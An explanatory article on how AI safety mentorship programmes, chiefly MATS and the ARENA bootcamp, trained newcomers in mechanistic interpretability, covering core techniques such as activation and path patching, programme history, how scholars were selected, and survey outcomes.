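# Mentorship programmes as a route into interpretability research

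## What are these mentorship programmes, and why did interpretability newcomers use them?

Mentorship programmes in AI safety are short, paid research fellowships. A newcomer spends two or three months on a project under an established researcher, usually in the same building as a few dozen other participants, and then looks for a job, a grant or a PhD place. The best known is the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, or MATS, which began in late 2021. By its own count, MATS has since supported over 500 researchers working with more than 100 mentors. It long called its participants scholars but now calls them fellows. A mentor and their participants form a stream.

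Between 2022 and 2024, many of these scholars worked on interpretability, research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internals. Most chose mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithms and representations a network has learned. Neel Nanda, one of the field's main mentors, compared this task on the podcast AXRP to recovering a program's source code from its compiled form.

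### What an interpretability researcher does

Given the unfinished sentence "When Anna and Tom reached the station, Tom handed the ticket to", a language model, which is a neural network trained to predict the next word, will most likely continue with "Anna". It learned to do this during training, which adjusted millions of numbers until the predictions were good, without anyone writing a rule. An interpretability researcher wants to know which parts of the network produced "Anna", and by what steps.

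The model turns each word into a long list of numbers, which it recomputes at each layer. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A researcher can record all of them and overwrite any of them, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

Attention heads are the components that move information from one word's position to another's. GPT-2 Small, an open model researchers have used to study sentences like this, has twelve heads in each of its twelve layers, and some have recognisable functions. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, and others, which researchers call name movers, copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation like this one.

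Deleting a head to test whether it matters can mislead. GPT-2 Small also has backup name movers, as Nanda points out in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a list he began publishing at the end of 2022. If a researcher deletes the main head, a later one performs its function instead, so the damage looks smaller than it should. Activation patching is a less disruptive test. The researcher runs the model again on a sentence in which Anna hands over the ticket, so that the right answer is "Tom", and then copies one head's activation from that run into the original run. If the prediction shifts from "Anna" towards "Tom", the head was carrying information about who gave the ticket to whom.

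Single neurons are harder to interpret than attention heads because many respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation in these years was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in German") than it has neurons. It would do this by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap.

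A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network meant to undo the overlap. It learns to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, in the hope that people can interpret each one. MATS lists an early, much-cited paper on the method, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, among those from its summer 2023 cohort.

Researchers can also change what a model does by adding a direction, called a steering vector, to its activations while it generates text. In a paper listed on MATS's *Winter 2023* page, Alex Turner and colleagues subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the difference back in. This turned negative text positive without retraining the model.

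### Few supervisors, small projects

In November 2022 the interpretability team at Conjecture, a London company, wrote up its discussions with researchers elsewhere. Conjecture's *Current Themes in Mechanistic Interpretability Research* names five organisations with people on the subject: Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and Conjecture itself. There were academics and independent researchers too, but most of the work happened outside universities. (Groups in natural language processing had studied the insides of language models for years. They and the safety researchers formed largely separate communities.)

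This closed off the usual way into a science, which is to learn research by joining a university group. Much of the experience in interpretability was in a handful of company teams, and companies tend to hire people who can already do research. Conjecture's team also doubted that newcomers should wait, because anyone who expected powerful AI soon had reason to think the academic route too slow.

There was also little to read. In *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda apologised for linking mostly to his own material and explained that few people were making any. In 2024, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* still described the accessible introductions as scattered across blog posts and lists. Reading alone was not enough to learn research. In his list of open problems, Nanda told beginners that the bar for starting was low but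 that good research was a difficult skill, which took several years to learn in a PhD and was especially hard to gain without a mentor. To find a mentor, he advised writing to researchers, preferably junior ones such as doctoral students, and added that his own capacity was limited.

Although supervision was scarce, the projects needed unusually few resources. Nanda wrote the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* for people with a single weekend, and argued that the bar for entry could be much lower than elsewhere in alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Beginners needed only a small model that somebody else had trained and code copied from a demonstration. Nanda told readers to use an online notebook with a free graphics processor and skip technical setup. An experiment such as patching one head in GPT-2 Small finishes quickly, so a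 beginner can try an idea, see that it is wrong and try another on the same afternoon.

The open problems were graded by difficulty, and the time they required fit a fellowship's schedule fairly well. An A problem should take a beginner a few days to two weeks after some preparation. A B problem takes at least several weeks. Nanda thought a C problem could easily fill a two- or three-month internship, about the length of the main part of MATS.

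Ordinary machine-learning libraries are designed to run models efficiently and do little to help researchers inspect or intervene on a model's internals. Conjecture's team called this a strong barrier to entry. Nanda was already writing a library to fix this, first called EasyTransformer and later TransformerLens.

Much of the case for easy entry comes from Nanda, who was recruiting for the field and said he was extremely biased about it. It is also uncertain whether findings from small models hold in much larger ones. When Filan asked him about this, Nanda said he was confused about it too. His best evidence was the induction head, an attention head that continues a pattern seen earlier in the text. He and his former colleagues at Anthropic had found it in two-layer models and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).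 GPT-3 has 175 billion. The induction head is one good example of a small-model finding that held in larger models, but it does not show that a circuit a scholar finds in a small model will do the same.

### Where MATS came from and how it works

MATS grew out of a trial by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a group at Stanford University concerned with threats to humanity's survival. In the autumn of 2021 its organisers asked the discussion leaders of a reading course on AI safety to recommend promising participants, interviewed them, and paid the successful candidates to work ten hours a week for six weeks. The only mentor was the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Participants worked through his reading list, then each wrote a post explaining and extending an existing piece of research. SERI wrote that December that Hubinger would use the posts to decide who went on to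 a two-month programme, where scholars would work on problems from a list he had drawn up. This first cohort ran in the winter of 2021–22.

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, funded the project by recommending grants of $195,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, SERI's partner. The sum rose to just over a million dollars for the second cohort, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*.

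The T in MATS stood for theory, and an organiser defined "alignment theory" as reasoning about alignment from first principles as opposed to running experiments. Interpretability, which is nearly all experiments, was not the programme's original purpose. It grew as MATS took on mentors who worked on it, because the programme was built to let mentors choose the research direction. By the winter of 2023–24, 52% of the scholars' presentations featured interpretability, according to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*.

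The organisers explained their reasoning in the spring 2022 call for the second cohort (SERI, 2022). Nobody yet knew which approach to alignment would work, so they wanted to support many at once, in the hope that they would not all fail together. They thought that working one to one with a mentor was the fastest way to learn research, and better for many people than reading alone. They also believed that many capable people were staying out of the field because they knew no mentors, had no peers to talk to, or could not take the risk. They expected a stipend, a shared office and an introduction to remove those barriers. They named mentors' time as the limiting constraint, so they preferred turning away a strong applicant to admitting a weak one.

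The *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* later described the aim more broadly, as expanding the "talent pipeline" for AI safety by preparing scholars to join existing organisations, found new ones or work independently. MATS (2026), now an independent nonprofit, still refers to a bottleneck in that pipeline in its call for the winter 2027 cohort. Since summer 2022, MATS has tried to "parallelize" the field as far as the supply of mentors and talent prudently allows, while conceding that slower, more careful growth would be wiser if there were more time.

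Much of the design is meant to help mentors. MATS arranges funding, housing and office space, and its staff help scholars who get stuck, so a researcher employed by a company can supervise several people without hiring them or holding a university post. Applicants apply to particular mentors, who set their own selection questions, so choosing a mentor's stream also means choosing a research agenda.

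By 2023 the programme had three phases. In the training phase, scholars studied part-time and remotely for about a month, using a general course on alignment and whatever their mentor assigned. The research phase was eight weeks of full-time work, which most scholars did in Berkeley, California. Halfway through, each scholar submitted a plan explaining which risk their project addressed and how it would help, and at the end each gave a ten-minute talk. Some then won a place in the extension phase, which gave them several months in Berkeley or London to finish the work.

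The format has varied since then. In the winter of 2023–24, only Nanda kept a full training phase. His scholars spent a month on a remote curriculum that ended in a research sprint, and their results helped determine who continued. The research phase now lasts ten to twelve weeks and the extension six to twelve months.

### Who taught interpretability, and what they worked on

SERI (2022) listed Nanda and Turner as mentors in its call for applications to the third cohort that autumn, and Lee Sharkey mentored in the same cohort. Four more of the mentors below joined for the winter of 2023–24. The descriptions of Nanda's, Sharkey's and Garriga-Alonso's agendas are based on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page, and the other four descriptions are based on the mentors' published research.

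| Mentor | First cohort as a mentor | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda | Winter 2022–23 | Reverse-engineering the algorithms in language models, with the long-term hope of telling an aligned model from a deceptive one |
| Lee Sharkey | Winter 2022–23 | Better basic methods, above all sparse autoencoders and their relatives |
| Alex Turner | Winter 2022–23 | How networks represent goals, and how to change behaviour by editing activations |
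| Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Winter 2023–24 | How networks plan ahead, and whether interpretability tools find the true circuit |
| Jessica Rumbelow | Winter 2023–24 | Generating the inputs that most strongly produce a given output, to expose what a model has learned |
| Jesse Hoogland | Winter 2023–24 | Developmental interpretability, the study of how structure forms inside a network during training |
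| Daniel Murfet | Winter 2023–24 | Singular learning theory, the mathematics behind Hoogland's approach |

Scholars' work could differ greatly between streams, as could what mentors asked of applicants. Turner's group studied a network that had learned to solve mazes, found eleven channels inside it that tracked the location of the goal, and partly redirected the network by altering them. Sharkey asked applicants to propose their own project, believing that mentoring works best when the scholar is driven to pursue the project. Nanda wanted evidence that applicants ran experiments and doubted their own results, but did not require interpretability experience.

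Two of the seven mentors had been scholars themselves. MATS's *Summer 2022* page lists Rumbelow as a fellow, and Hoogland was in the next cohort before founding Timaeus, a research organisation for developmental interpretability. The mentors were also fairly closely connected, since all of them except Turner co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors.

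Before he became a mentor, Nanda had worked in both kinds of workplace open to an interpretability researcher at the time. After graduating from Cambridge he did several research internships, then joined Anthropic, where he worked with Chris Olah on reverse-engineering transformers. He left to work independently, and analysed a small network that had learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later finds the general rule. While independent, he also wrote tutorials, the software library and the list of open problems, and signed up as a MATS mentor. Early in 2023 he moved to DeepMind, now Google DeepMind, and later led its mechanistic interpretability team. A beginner who joined his MATS stream may well have learned the subject from his tutorials, written a first experiment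 with his library and picked the problem from his list.

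## How did the ARENA bootcamp prepare people for interpretability research?

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a four-to-five-week course in London that teaches people to program AI safety experiments. Participants work through coding exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants, and spend the last week on their own small capstone project. ARENA pays for travel, housing and meals but gives no stipend.

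ARENA was modelled on the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), a course run by Redwood Research. O'Rourke and McDougall explain in *ARENA 2.0*, their report on the second run, that they combined MLAB's exercises with a deep learning curriculum by Jacob Hilton and drew much of the interpretability chapter from Nanda's free tutorials. Callum McDougall founded ARENA and wrote or assembled much of its material. He later joined Google DeepMind's interpretability team but still helped teach the course in 2026.

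ARENA's first run had five full-time participants. The second lasted six weeks in May and June 2023, in a London office shared with MATS scholars. By the fourth, in September 2024, ARENA had moved to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch that also houses safety organisations and several fellowships. Each run since then has lasted five weeks, with an optional first week. Entry has become harder, and for the eighth run, in May and June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications and made 30 offers.

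Anyone can do the exercises online for free. Soon after the second run, the site had had more than 2,800 visitors, and over 300 people had joined a chat group for remote learners. McDougall also set monthly puzzles in which readers work out what algorithm a tiny network has learned. These inspired Bau Lab's later series, *Mech Interp Puzzles*.

### From building a transformer to inspecting one

Participants begin the interpretability chapter by writing and training their own transformer, based on the design of GPT-2. This shows them how the model's parts fit together. For each word, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Every attention head reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. The final prediction depends on the total, so a researcher can ask how much each head contributed.

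Participants then switch to TransformerLens, Nanda's library, which loads a trained model and gives each internal activation a name. They can run a sentence through GPT-2 Small, save all the activations and plot which earlier words a given head attended to. To intervene, they write a hook, a short function that the library runs at a chosen point in the computation and can overwrite the activation there. Deleting a head takes a few lines of code. The library handles much of the engineering, which participants already understand because they have just built a transformer by hand.

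Induction heads come next, as an easy first case because their behaviour is simple to trigger. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda describes two heads that work together to continue a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A head in an early layer records, at the position of "Potter", that the previous word was "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head, in a later layer, uses that record to attend to "Potter" and raise its score as the next word.

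The usual test is to give the model a string of random words twice. The model can't predict the first copy, so if it predicts the second well, it must be using the first. The attention heads responsible show a diagonal stripe in a plot of which words attend to which.

### Working through the indirect object exercise

The chapter's main exercise replicates *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small completes two-name sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Tom. In one example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is the indirect object, Mary. A simple procedure can find the answer by listing the names, striking out any that occur twice and outputting the one left. The researchers wanted to know whether the model does something similar.

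They first needed to measure how well the model performs. A model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. They measured performance as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If this difference is d, the model gives "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John". Over 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because other words could also follow. Taking the difference removes whatever raises both names equally, such as the model's prediction that a name should come next, so it measures only how strongly the model favors one name over the other.

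The second ingredient is a corrupted prompt, a sentence with the same grammar but without the information under study. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". No name repeats, so no answer is clearly right. They had tried setting a head's output to zero, but this gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on the head's average output. Averaging a head's output over ordinary two-name sentences would not have worked, because they all repeat a name and the average would preserve that information.

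Ordinary activation patching has a weakness here. Changing an early head changes everything that depends on it, so a researcher cannot tell whether the head writes the answer or passes information to another head that does. Path patching separates the two cases:

1. Run the model on the corrupted sentence and save the output of one head.
2. Run it on the original sentence, but let the saved output reach only one destination, at first the final prediction. All the other heads keep their original activations.
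3. Measure the logit difference again. A large fall means that the head was directly supporting "Mary".
4. Repeat for each of the 144 heads.

Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Researchers number layers and heads from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer. Patching 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the difference sharply. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so these two heads normally push against the right answer.

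The three helpful heads attended strongly to "Mary", so Wang and colleagues guessed that they copy whichever name they attend to. To check, they calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to one name. For the three heads, known as name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The two opposing heads lower the score of whatever name they attend to, and the researchers speculated that this hedging protects the model from confident mistakes.

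The next step is to work backwards from the name movers' queries, the numbers that determine what a head looks for. Path patching finds four heads that change these queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". Those four depend on heads that detect the repetition, including some induction heads. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups.

ARENA's version started from Nanda's TransformerLens notebook, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, which reproduces part of the analysis. McDougall describes the rest of the work in *How ARENA course material gets made*. While replicating the paper, he found that path patching had many variants, some of them complicated. He therefore started the exercises with the simplest one, from a single head to the final value of the residual stream, and participants build up from there.

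### Which skills the exercises leave out

Someone who finishes this exercise has practised much of an interpretability researcher's routine. They have turned a vague question into a measurement, built a control sentence, chosen an intervention that can distinguish between two explanations, and tested a guess about an attention head with a different kind of experiment. They can also read and adapt other people's code, which a scholar with ten weeks for a project needs to do from the first day.

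Participants have not had to choose the question. Wang and colleagues picked this task partly because a simple procedure solves it, and participants are given the task, the measure and the knowledge that there is a circuit to find. McDougall also deliberately made the course easier to work through. He usually added a hint where he had got stuck himself, and he tried to end each section with a satisfying result. He left out causal tracing, another well-known method, partly because it required careful execution of an exact algorithm and seemed unsatisfying for students. These are good decisions for a course, but researchers get no hints, and much of their work is careful execution that produces nothing satisfying.

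Judging when an explanation is good enough is harder still. The published circuit failed the most demanding of the researchers' own tests. They also mostly left aside the layers between the attention layers, although the model could not do the task when they removed all but the first of these layers. Whether such gaps matter depends on what the explanation is for. A beginner can hardly learn to judge this from one worked example, and a mentor can help.

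The capstone gives participants some practice in open-ended work. In its call for the seventh run, ARENA suggested using path patching on a different circuit or improving the method itself. In 2023 one group studied why the maze-solving network that Turner's team had analysed pursued the wrong goal in new mazes. Another group, mentored by Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the indirect object paper, traced how information moves through language models on long prompts. Nearly half the participants were still working on some form of their capstone when the report came out. But O'Rourke and McDougall had no consistent way to assess the projects, and wanted later ones marked for originality, depth of understanding and whether others could replicate them.

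### How the interpretability share changed

In 2023, transformers and interpretability took up eight of the 24 taught days. O'Rourke and McDougall thought this was too much. They saw good reasons to teach the subject, such as that it gives quick feedback and needs only modest computing power, but they also believed it was popular with newcomers partly because courses like theirs had produced so much material on it. They planned to spend more time on other approaches to alignment.

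For its fourth run, ARENA added a week on evaluations, which test what a model can do or is inclined to do. Interpretability, evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) now had one week each, so interpretability's share of the taught course fell from a third to a quarter, counting the optional introductory week. In autumn 2025, several participants who found the course too short said that interpretability could fill two weeks.

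The content of that week has changed too. Early in 2026 McDougall wrote a chapter on "alignment science", which covers subjects such as why models become misaligned and how to interpret models that reason in text before answering. In its call for the ninth run (October and November 2026), ARENA listed steering vectors, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) and "pragmatic interpretability" among the week's main topics. The list still included induction heads and the indirect object exercise, but not sparse autoencoders, which were on the eighth run's list.

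Mechanistic interpretability was the eighth cohort's favourite part of the ARENA course, chosen by 9 of 26. In the previous cohort, 15 of 29 had chosen it. One participant in the eighth cohort asked whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on the subject, given what employers now wanted.

### What participants said they gained

The 2023 survey results were encouraging but crude, with 14 of 16 respondents strongly agreeing that they had gained practical skills they would need in their ideal job. Since 2025, ARENA has asked participants to rate themselves from 1 to 10 before and after the course. The next table also includes the fourth run, which has no earlier rating for comparison.

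| Run | Participants | Confidence in interpretability | Confidence in identifying circuits | Confirmed safety post at the end | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | 33 | 5.64 out of 7 afterwards, on three tasks | – | 4 | 24 |
| 5.0, Apr–May 2025 | 28 | 3.4 to 6.1 | 4.0 to 8.0 | 8, most held beforehand | 19 |
| 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | 27 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 4.2 to 7.9 | 4 | 23 |
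| 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.2 to 8.7 | None reported | 24, plus 4 in hiring processes |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 3.7 to 6.4 | 4.3 to 7.9 | 6, all held beforehand | 13, plus 6 in hiring processes |

Participants' confidence rose in every run that measured it, and it rose more for identifying circuits than for interpretability as a whole. This is roughly what one would expect from a week built around a worked circuit, because people learn the procedure and see how much of the field it doesn't cover. In its report on the fifth run, ARENA described the week as turning beginners into competent practitioners who could contribute to research, but a self-rating of 6.1 out of 10 is weak support for that claim.

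All these figures are self-reports, and ARENA did not survey a comparison group, such as applicants it narrowly rejected. The ratings may understate how much participants learned. Some participants in the sixth run told ARENA that they had rated themselves too highly at the start because they did not realise how much they didn't know. When ARENA asked the next cohort about this, roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and rated themselves accurately.

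ARENA's closest substitute for a comparison is asking participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material alone. The average answers for the interpretability week ranged from 2.4 to 3.7 weeks, so by their own estimate the course saved them between one and three weeks. That is a modest saving for people who could have done the same exercises at home for free, but it assumes they would have finished them. One participant in 2026 said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, and many others named the people they had met.

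### Jobs, costs and fellowships

ARENA reported that four of the 33 participants in its fourth run had secured full-time safety posts, 24 were applying for such posts or planning to, and two had become less certain that AI safety was the right field for them. The four may not owe their posts to the course, as five weeks is very little time to find a job and get through a hiring process. In the fifth run, most of the people with confirmed posts had them before they arrived, and in the eighth, all six did.

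A reader criticised the fourth report for leaving out costs, which meant nobody could compare ARENA with other ways of training people. The reader also doubted that five weeks with all expenses paid was a cheap way for people to discover that AI safety did not suit them, since a weekend hackathon could do the same. ARENA replied that it was among the most cost-effective programmes of its kind. It said it chose participants carefully and paid no stipends, so each extra person cost relatively little. It considered attrition low, with two people out of 33 deciding against the field, and said it provided four weeks of training, whereas hackathons only introduced people to the work.

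ARENA's reply did not give a total cost. Another commenter found a grant of £245,895 from Open Philanthropy and asked whether it had paid for this run. If it did, the cost was about £7,450 per participant. That seems reasonable if the course changes what people go on to do, but poor value if most of them were heading into safety work anyway. ARENA's surveys are not enough to determine which is true, yet in its reply ARENA cited the four posts and the 24 job-seekers as if the course had produced them.

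Attrition is also hard to judge on the last day of a course. A commenter on the 2023 report worried that ARENA had trained people to make AI more capable. The organisers answered that they selected for interest in alignment and that participants' median estimate of their chance of a career in technical safety was over 70%. But one participant wrote that there was a good chance they would be working on capabilities within a year. They preferred alignment, but they had been wholly or partly without funding for months and would need a job.

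Some participants went on to mentored research. Several from the second run went directly to a summer fellowship run by ERA in Cambridge. For the five from the first run, later steps included MATS streams, internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and interpretability work at EleutherAI, a group that builds open models. ARENA also lists MATS and two London fellowships, LASR Labs and Pivotal, among its alumni's destinations, but gives no numbers. Some people in the eighth cohort had instead recently finished a fellowship and came to ARENA for stronger programming skills.

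Fellows who never took the ARENA course also used its exercises. One of Nanda's MATS cohorts used them extensively in its training phase, and 6 of its 15 members rated them among their three most helpful resources.

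## How did an interpretability stream choose and train its scholars?

Applicants to Nanda's stream for the winter of 2023–24 had to do a small piece of research to be considered. MATS opened applications on 20 October 2023 and gave them until 10 November, a week less than most other applicants had, because the stream began with five weeks of remote training. Each applicant spent about ten hours on a small open problem of their choice in mechanistic interpretability and showed Nanda their progress. He set a limit of 16 hours for fairness. That is enough time to check, for example, whether the attention heads in the known circuit for two-name sentences still matter when the wording changes.

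MATS later posted Nanda's advice on what he looked for. He preferred a small claim with careful evidence to a fascinating but overstated one, and he warned that newcomers tend to read and think too much and run too few experiments. Applicants could be fairly good at everything or excellent at one thing. He gave little weight to enthusiasm, because it is easy to fake. He also wanted people who were excited by the same research questions as he was, though he found this hard to define and advised applicants not to optimise for it.

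Nanda accepted 30 people into the training phase, which began on 20 November.

### Three weeks of study and a two-week sprint

Trainees studied part-time for the first three weeks and mostly directed themselves. In a programme document that MATS posted online, Nanda suggested they spend a third of their time coding alone, a third reading and discussing papers, a sixth programming in pairs and a sixth at whichever events seemed most important. All the events were optional.

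At some of these events, Nanda did research live while the trainees watched. Published papers usually leave out most of the wrong guesses and dead ends, so watching a researcher work is one of the few ways to see how they decide what to try next. He also lectured on the core techniques and on sparse autoencoders, and brainstormed open problems with the group. Reading groups covered four papers, including the indirect object study that ARENA teaches and two on superposition and how to undo it. One discussion group discussed the question "Is Mech Interp Useful?"

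The last two weeks were a full-time research sprint. Trainees worked in pairs on a project, and Nanda used mainly the results to decide who would continue. Ten of the 30 went on to Berkeley, where the main phase began on 8 January. The successful pairs kept working on their sprint projects, so scholars arrived with some results and a partner they had already worked with. In the previous round, nine of the 19 people who completed the training continued.

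Another 14 people audited the training, knowing from the start that they could not go on to the research phase. They could do the sprint, but as far as MATS knows, none did.

Some participants received no stipend. In its October call, MATS had announced $4,800 for each of Nanda's scholars for the training phase, but money was short that winter. MATS had already cut the hourly rate for the main programme from $40 to $30, which paid for about 18 more scholars. In the end, 24 trainees received the stipend and 15 other people took part without one. That is five fewer people than the 44 trainees and auditors, so it is unclear how many of the unpaid participants were auditors. But at least six of the 30 people competing for a place must have been unpaid.

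### Why Nanda used a work sample

A degree or a list of publications mostly shows what an applicant has had the opportunity to do. In 2023 few people had been able to do interpretability research, so a mentor who relied on publications would have had a small pool to choose from. Ten hours of research let applicants show how they pick a question, what they do when an experiment fails and whether they notice flaws in their own argument. The two-week sprint then tested the same abilities on a larger project, where more could go wrong, and also tested how well the applicant worked with a partner.

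Reading a write-up also takes the mentor far less time than supervising someone for ten weeks to find out whether they can do research. Of the mentors MATS surveyed that winter, 95% said an additional scholar would have taken time from their own projects. MATS also believed that most of the programme's value would come from a few exceptional people, so it wanted selection to distinguish the very best applicants from the good ones, even though it expected this to put off some promising candidates.

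The task does seem to let in people without the usual credentials. In 2025 Nanda listed the backgrounds of 33 scholars from his four most recent cohorts. Nine were doctoral students or recent PhD graduates in machine learning, but seven were undergraduates, five were former software engineers and two were quantitative traders. Five of his eight scholars that summer had started with very little interpretability experience.

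It is harder to know whether the task finds the best researchers. Nanda calls his own assessments "super noisy". The evidence about the alternatives is better, because MATS (2026) compared several cohorts' applications with the ratings mentors later gave their scholars. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but barely correlated with the ratings. Adding education, expertise and, where available, reviewers' scores helped only somewhat. In MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, this information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts.

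These results probably understate how well the criteria predict performance. Mentors rated only the people who were admitted, and if nearly all of them can program well, differences in programming skill will not explain much of the variation in ratings. The results are still a reason to be wary of choosing researchers by coding score. The criteria did not include a ten-hour research task like Nanda's, so his method may predict performance better than they do or just as poorly.

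### What it cost the applicants

All applicants worked without pay, and most were not accepted. Nanda has said that he designed the task to be useful whatever the outcome, and that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to decide on a research career. This is plausible for people who were already curious about the subject, but applicants who felt they had wasted a weekend had less reason to tell him.

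The cut after training was harder on applicants. Two thirds of the trainees had spent five weeks training, two of them full-time, and then had to find something else to do. In winter 2023–24 the training ended on 22 December, 17 days before the start in Berkeley, so trainees had to keep the next ten weeks free without knowing whether they would need them. A commenter on SERI MATS's summer 2023 call had raised the same problem. They had heard of people who learned only near the end of training that they would not continue, by which time they had missed other summer opportunities. The comments also mention anecdotes that Nanda's previous winter stream had been "particularly cutthroat".

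Nanda told applicants that some people found the competition very stressful, but he thought trainees were nice to each other, partly because they needed partners for the sprint. He later warned that the lack of structure did not suit everyone, and that anyone with a full-time job might struggle to find the time.

MATS thought the training was probably worthwhile even for people who went no further, and published two supporting testimonials. Jay Bailey, who trained in winter 2022–23 but did not reach the in-person phase, called the stream demanding but said there was "no shame" in finding it did not suit you. Taking part had helped Bailey work out whether to pursue interpretability long term. Itamar Pres, who trained in summer 2023, was still "figuring things out" during the sprint but came away more confident, more sceptical and eager to do more.

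MATS chose which testimonials to print, and neither is from the winter 2023–24 group. Another trainee from 2023 gave a fairly similar account on a personal website. The trainee had looked for superposition in the attention heads that GPT-2 XL uses to recall facts. The results were unsatisfactory and the trainee did not reach the research phase, but described it as a great experience and hoped to get further next time. MATS did not select this account, but it is only slightly better evidence, because people rarely complain about a fellowship on the site where they list their achievements.

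MATS also pointed to the auditors, who had chosen to take part with no chance of a place. This shows demand for the teaching, but apparently none of them did the sprint, so it is poor evidence that two weeks of competitive research are worthwhile for someone who then doesn't get a place. Nanda's later surveys are more relevant. He reported in 2025 that the median participant rated the training as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time.

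### How other streams chose

Most mentors that winter selected their scholars before the programme began and made no further cut until the extension phase. Many asked applicants written questions. Rumbelow, for example, asked what applicants could find out about a trained model's training data if they could query the model as often as they liked but not look inside it. Rumbelow also asked what would change if they could, in addition, see how the model's outputs responded to small changes in the input. Someone who had thought about the problem could answer in an evening, without running anything.

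Sharkey asked applicants for a project proposal. He also considered their scientific background, mathematics, engineering and knowledge of safety research, and whether they were conscientious enough to finish a project. He expected that inventing their own topic would neither help nor hurt their chances. He liked people who could find good directions on their own, but thought most applicants would be worse than he was at finding directions that interested him.

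MATS also bought programming tests from CodeSignal for streams that ran experiments, but could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. Of the accepted scholars, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. One mentor rejected an applicant with a perfect score and another with a nearly perfect one, then said in a survey that they wished their applicants had more programming experience.

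Interviews were common by the following summer. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* describes an applicant who answered questions for 13 mentors, interviewed with 12 and received five offers, an unusually high number. This took 31 hours in total, about twice the limit for Nanda's task. Most of the interviews lasted 15 to 30 minutes, and many focused on research ideas. The applicant concluded that machine-learning research close to the mentor's interests mattered much more than other experience. Nanda commented that for his own stream he relied heavily on a work task, held no interviews and prioritised quite different things.

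MATS accepted 15% of 429 applicants overall for its winter 2023–24 programme. That figure includes Nanda's trainees only if they reached the research phase. Individual mentors accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. People could apply to several mentors, so their overall chance of getting in was higher than their chance with a typical mentor.

### How selection has changed since

Nanda has kept the same basic process, but trainees are now less likely to get a place after training. They get much more notice of the decision than they used to.

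| Main phase | People in training | Places | Gap between training and main phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 19 completed it | 9 | About 1 week |
| Winter 2023–24 | 30 | 10 | 2 weeks |
| Winter 2026 | About 32 | About 8 | 9 weeks |
| Summer 2026 | About 32 | About 8 | 12 weeks |

Decisions for the summer 2026 round were due in mid-March, for a main phase starting in June (Ha, 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*). Applicants turned down in March still had more than two months to make other summer plans. Training is also paid again. According to MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* for the winter 2026 cohort, trainees who do not advance past this phase receive $4,800, and MATS encourages them to reapply.

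The application task has grown to about 12 hours, with a maximum of 20, plus up to two more for writing a summary. Since at least 2025, Nanda has strongly recommended that applicants use language models for it, and he gives them a file of tutorials, papers and library code to paste into a model, because he wants to see how they would really work as researchers. He holds them responsible for the quality of the result and rejects write-ups that read like careless machine output. As models get better at writing code, the task must depend more on choosing a good question and noticing when the answer is wrong.

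The training phase has also become less all-or-nothing than it was in 2023, because Nanda does more for the people he turns away. In summer 2025, he helped eight to ten of them write papers based on their sprint projects, and five found other mentors in the same MATS cohort as a result of taking part. If the group was about as large as later ones, at least a third of those who missed a place in his stream still got a mentor or a paper.

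The rest of MATS changed more. Until 2026, streams did most of the reviewing of their own applicants. For summer 2026, MATS introduced a central review that used language models to screen out clearly unsuitable applicants and score the rest against rubrics. In the track for experimental work, research skills made up half the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Mentors then reviewed and ranked the applicants who got through. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants, of whom 804 reached the mentors and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A MATS place had become much harder to get than in winter 2023–24, although the programme was twice the size.

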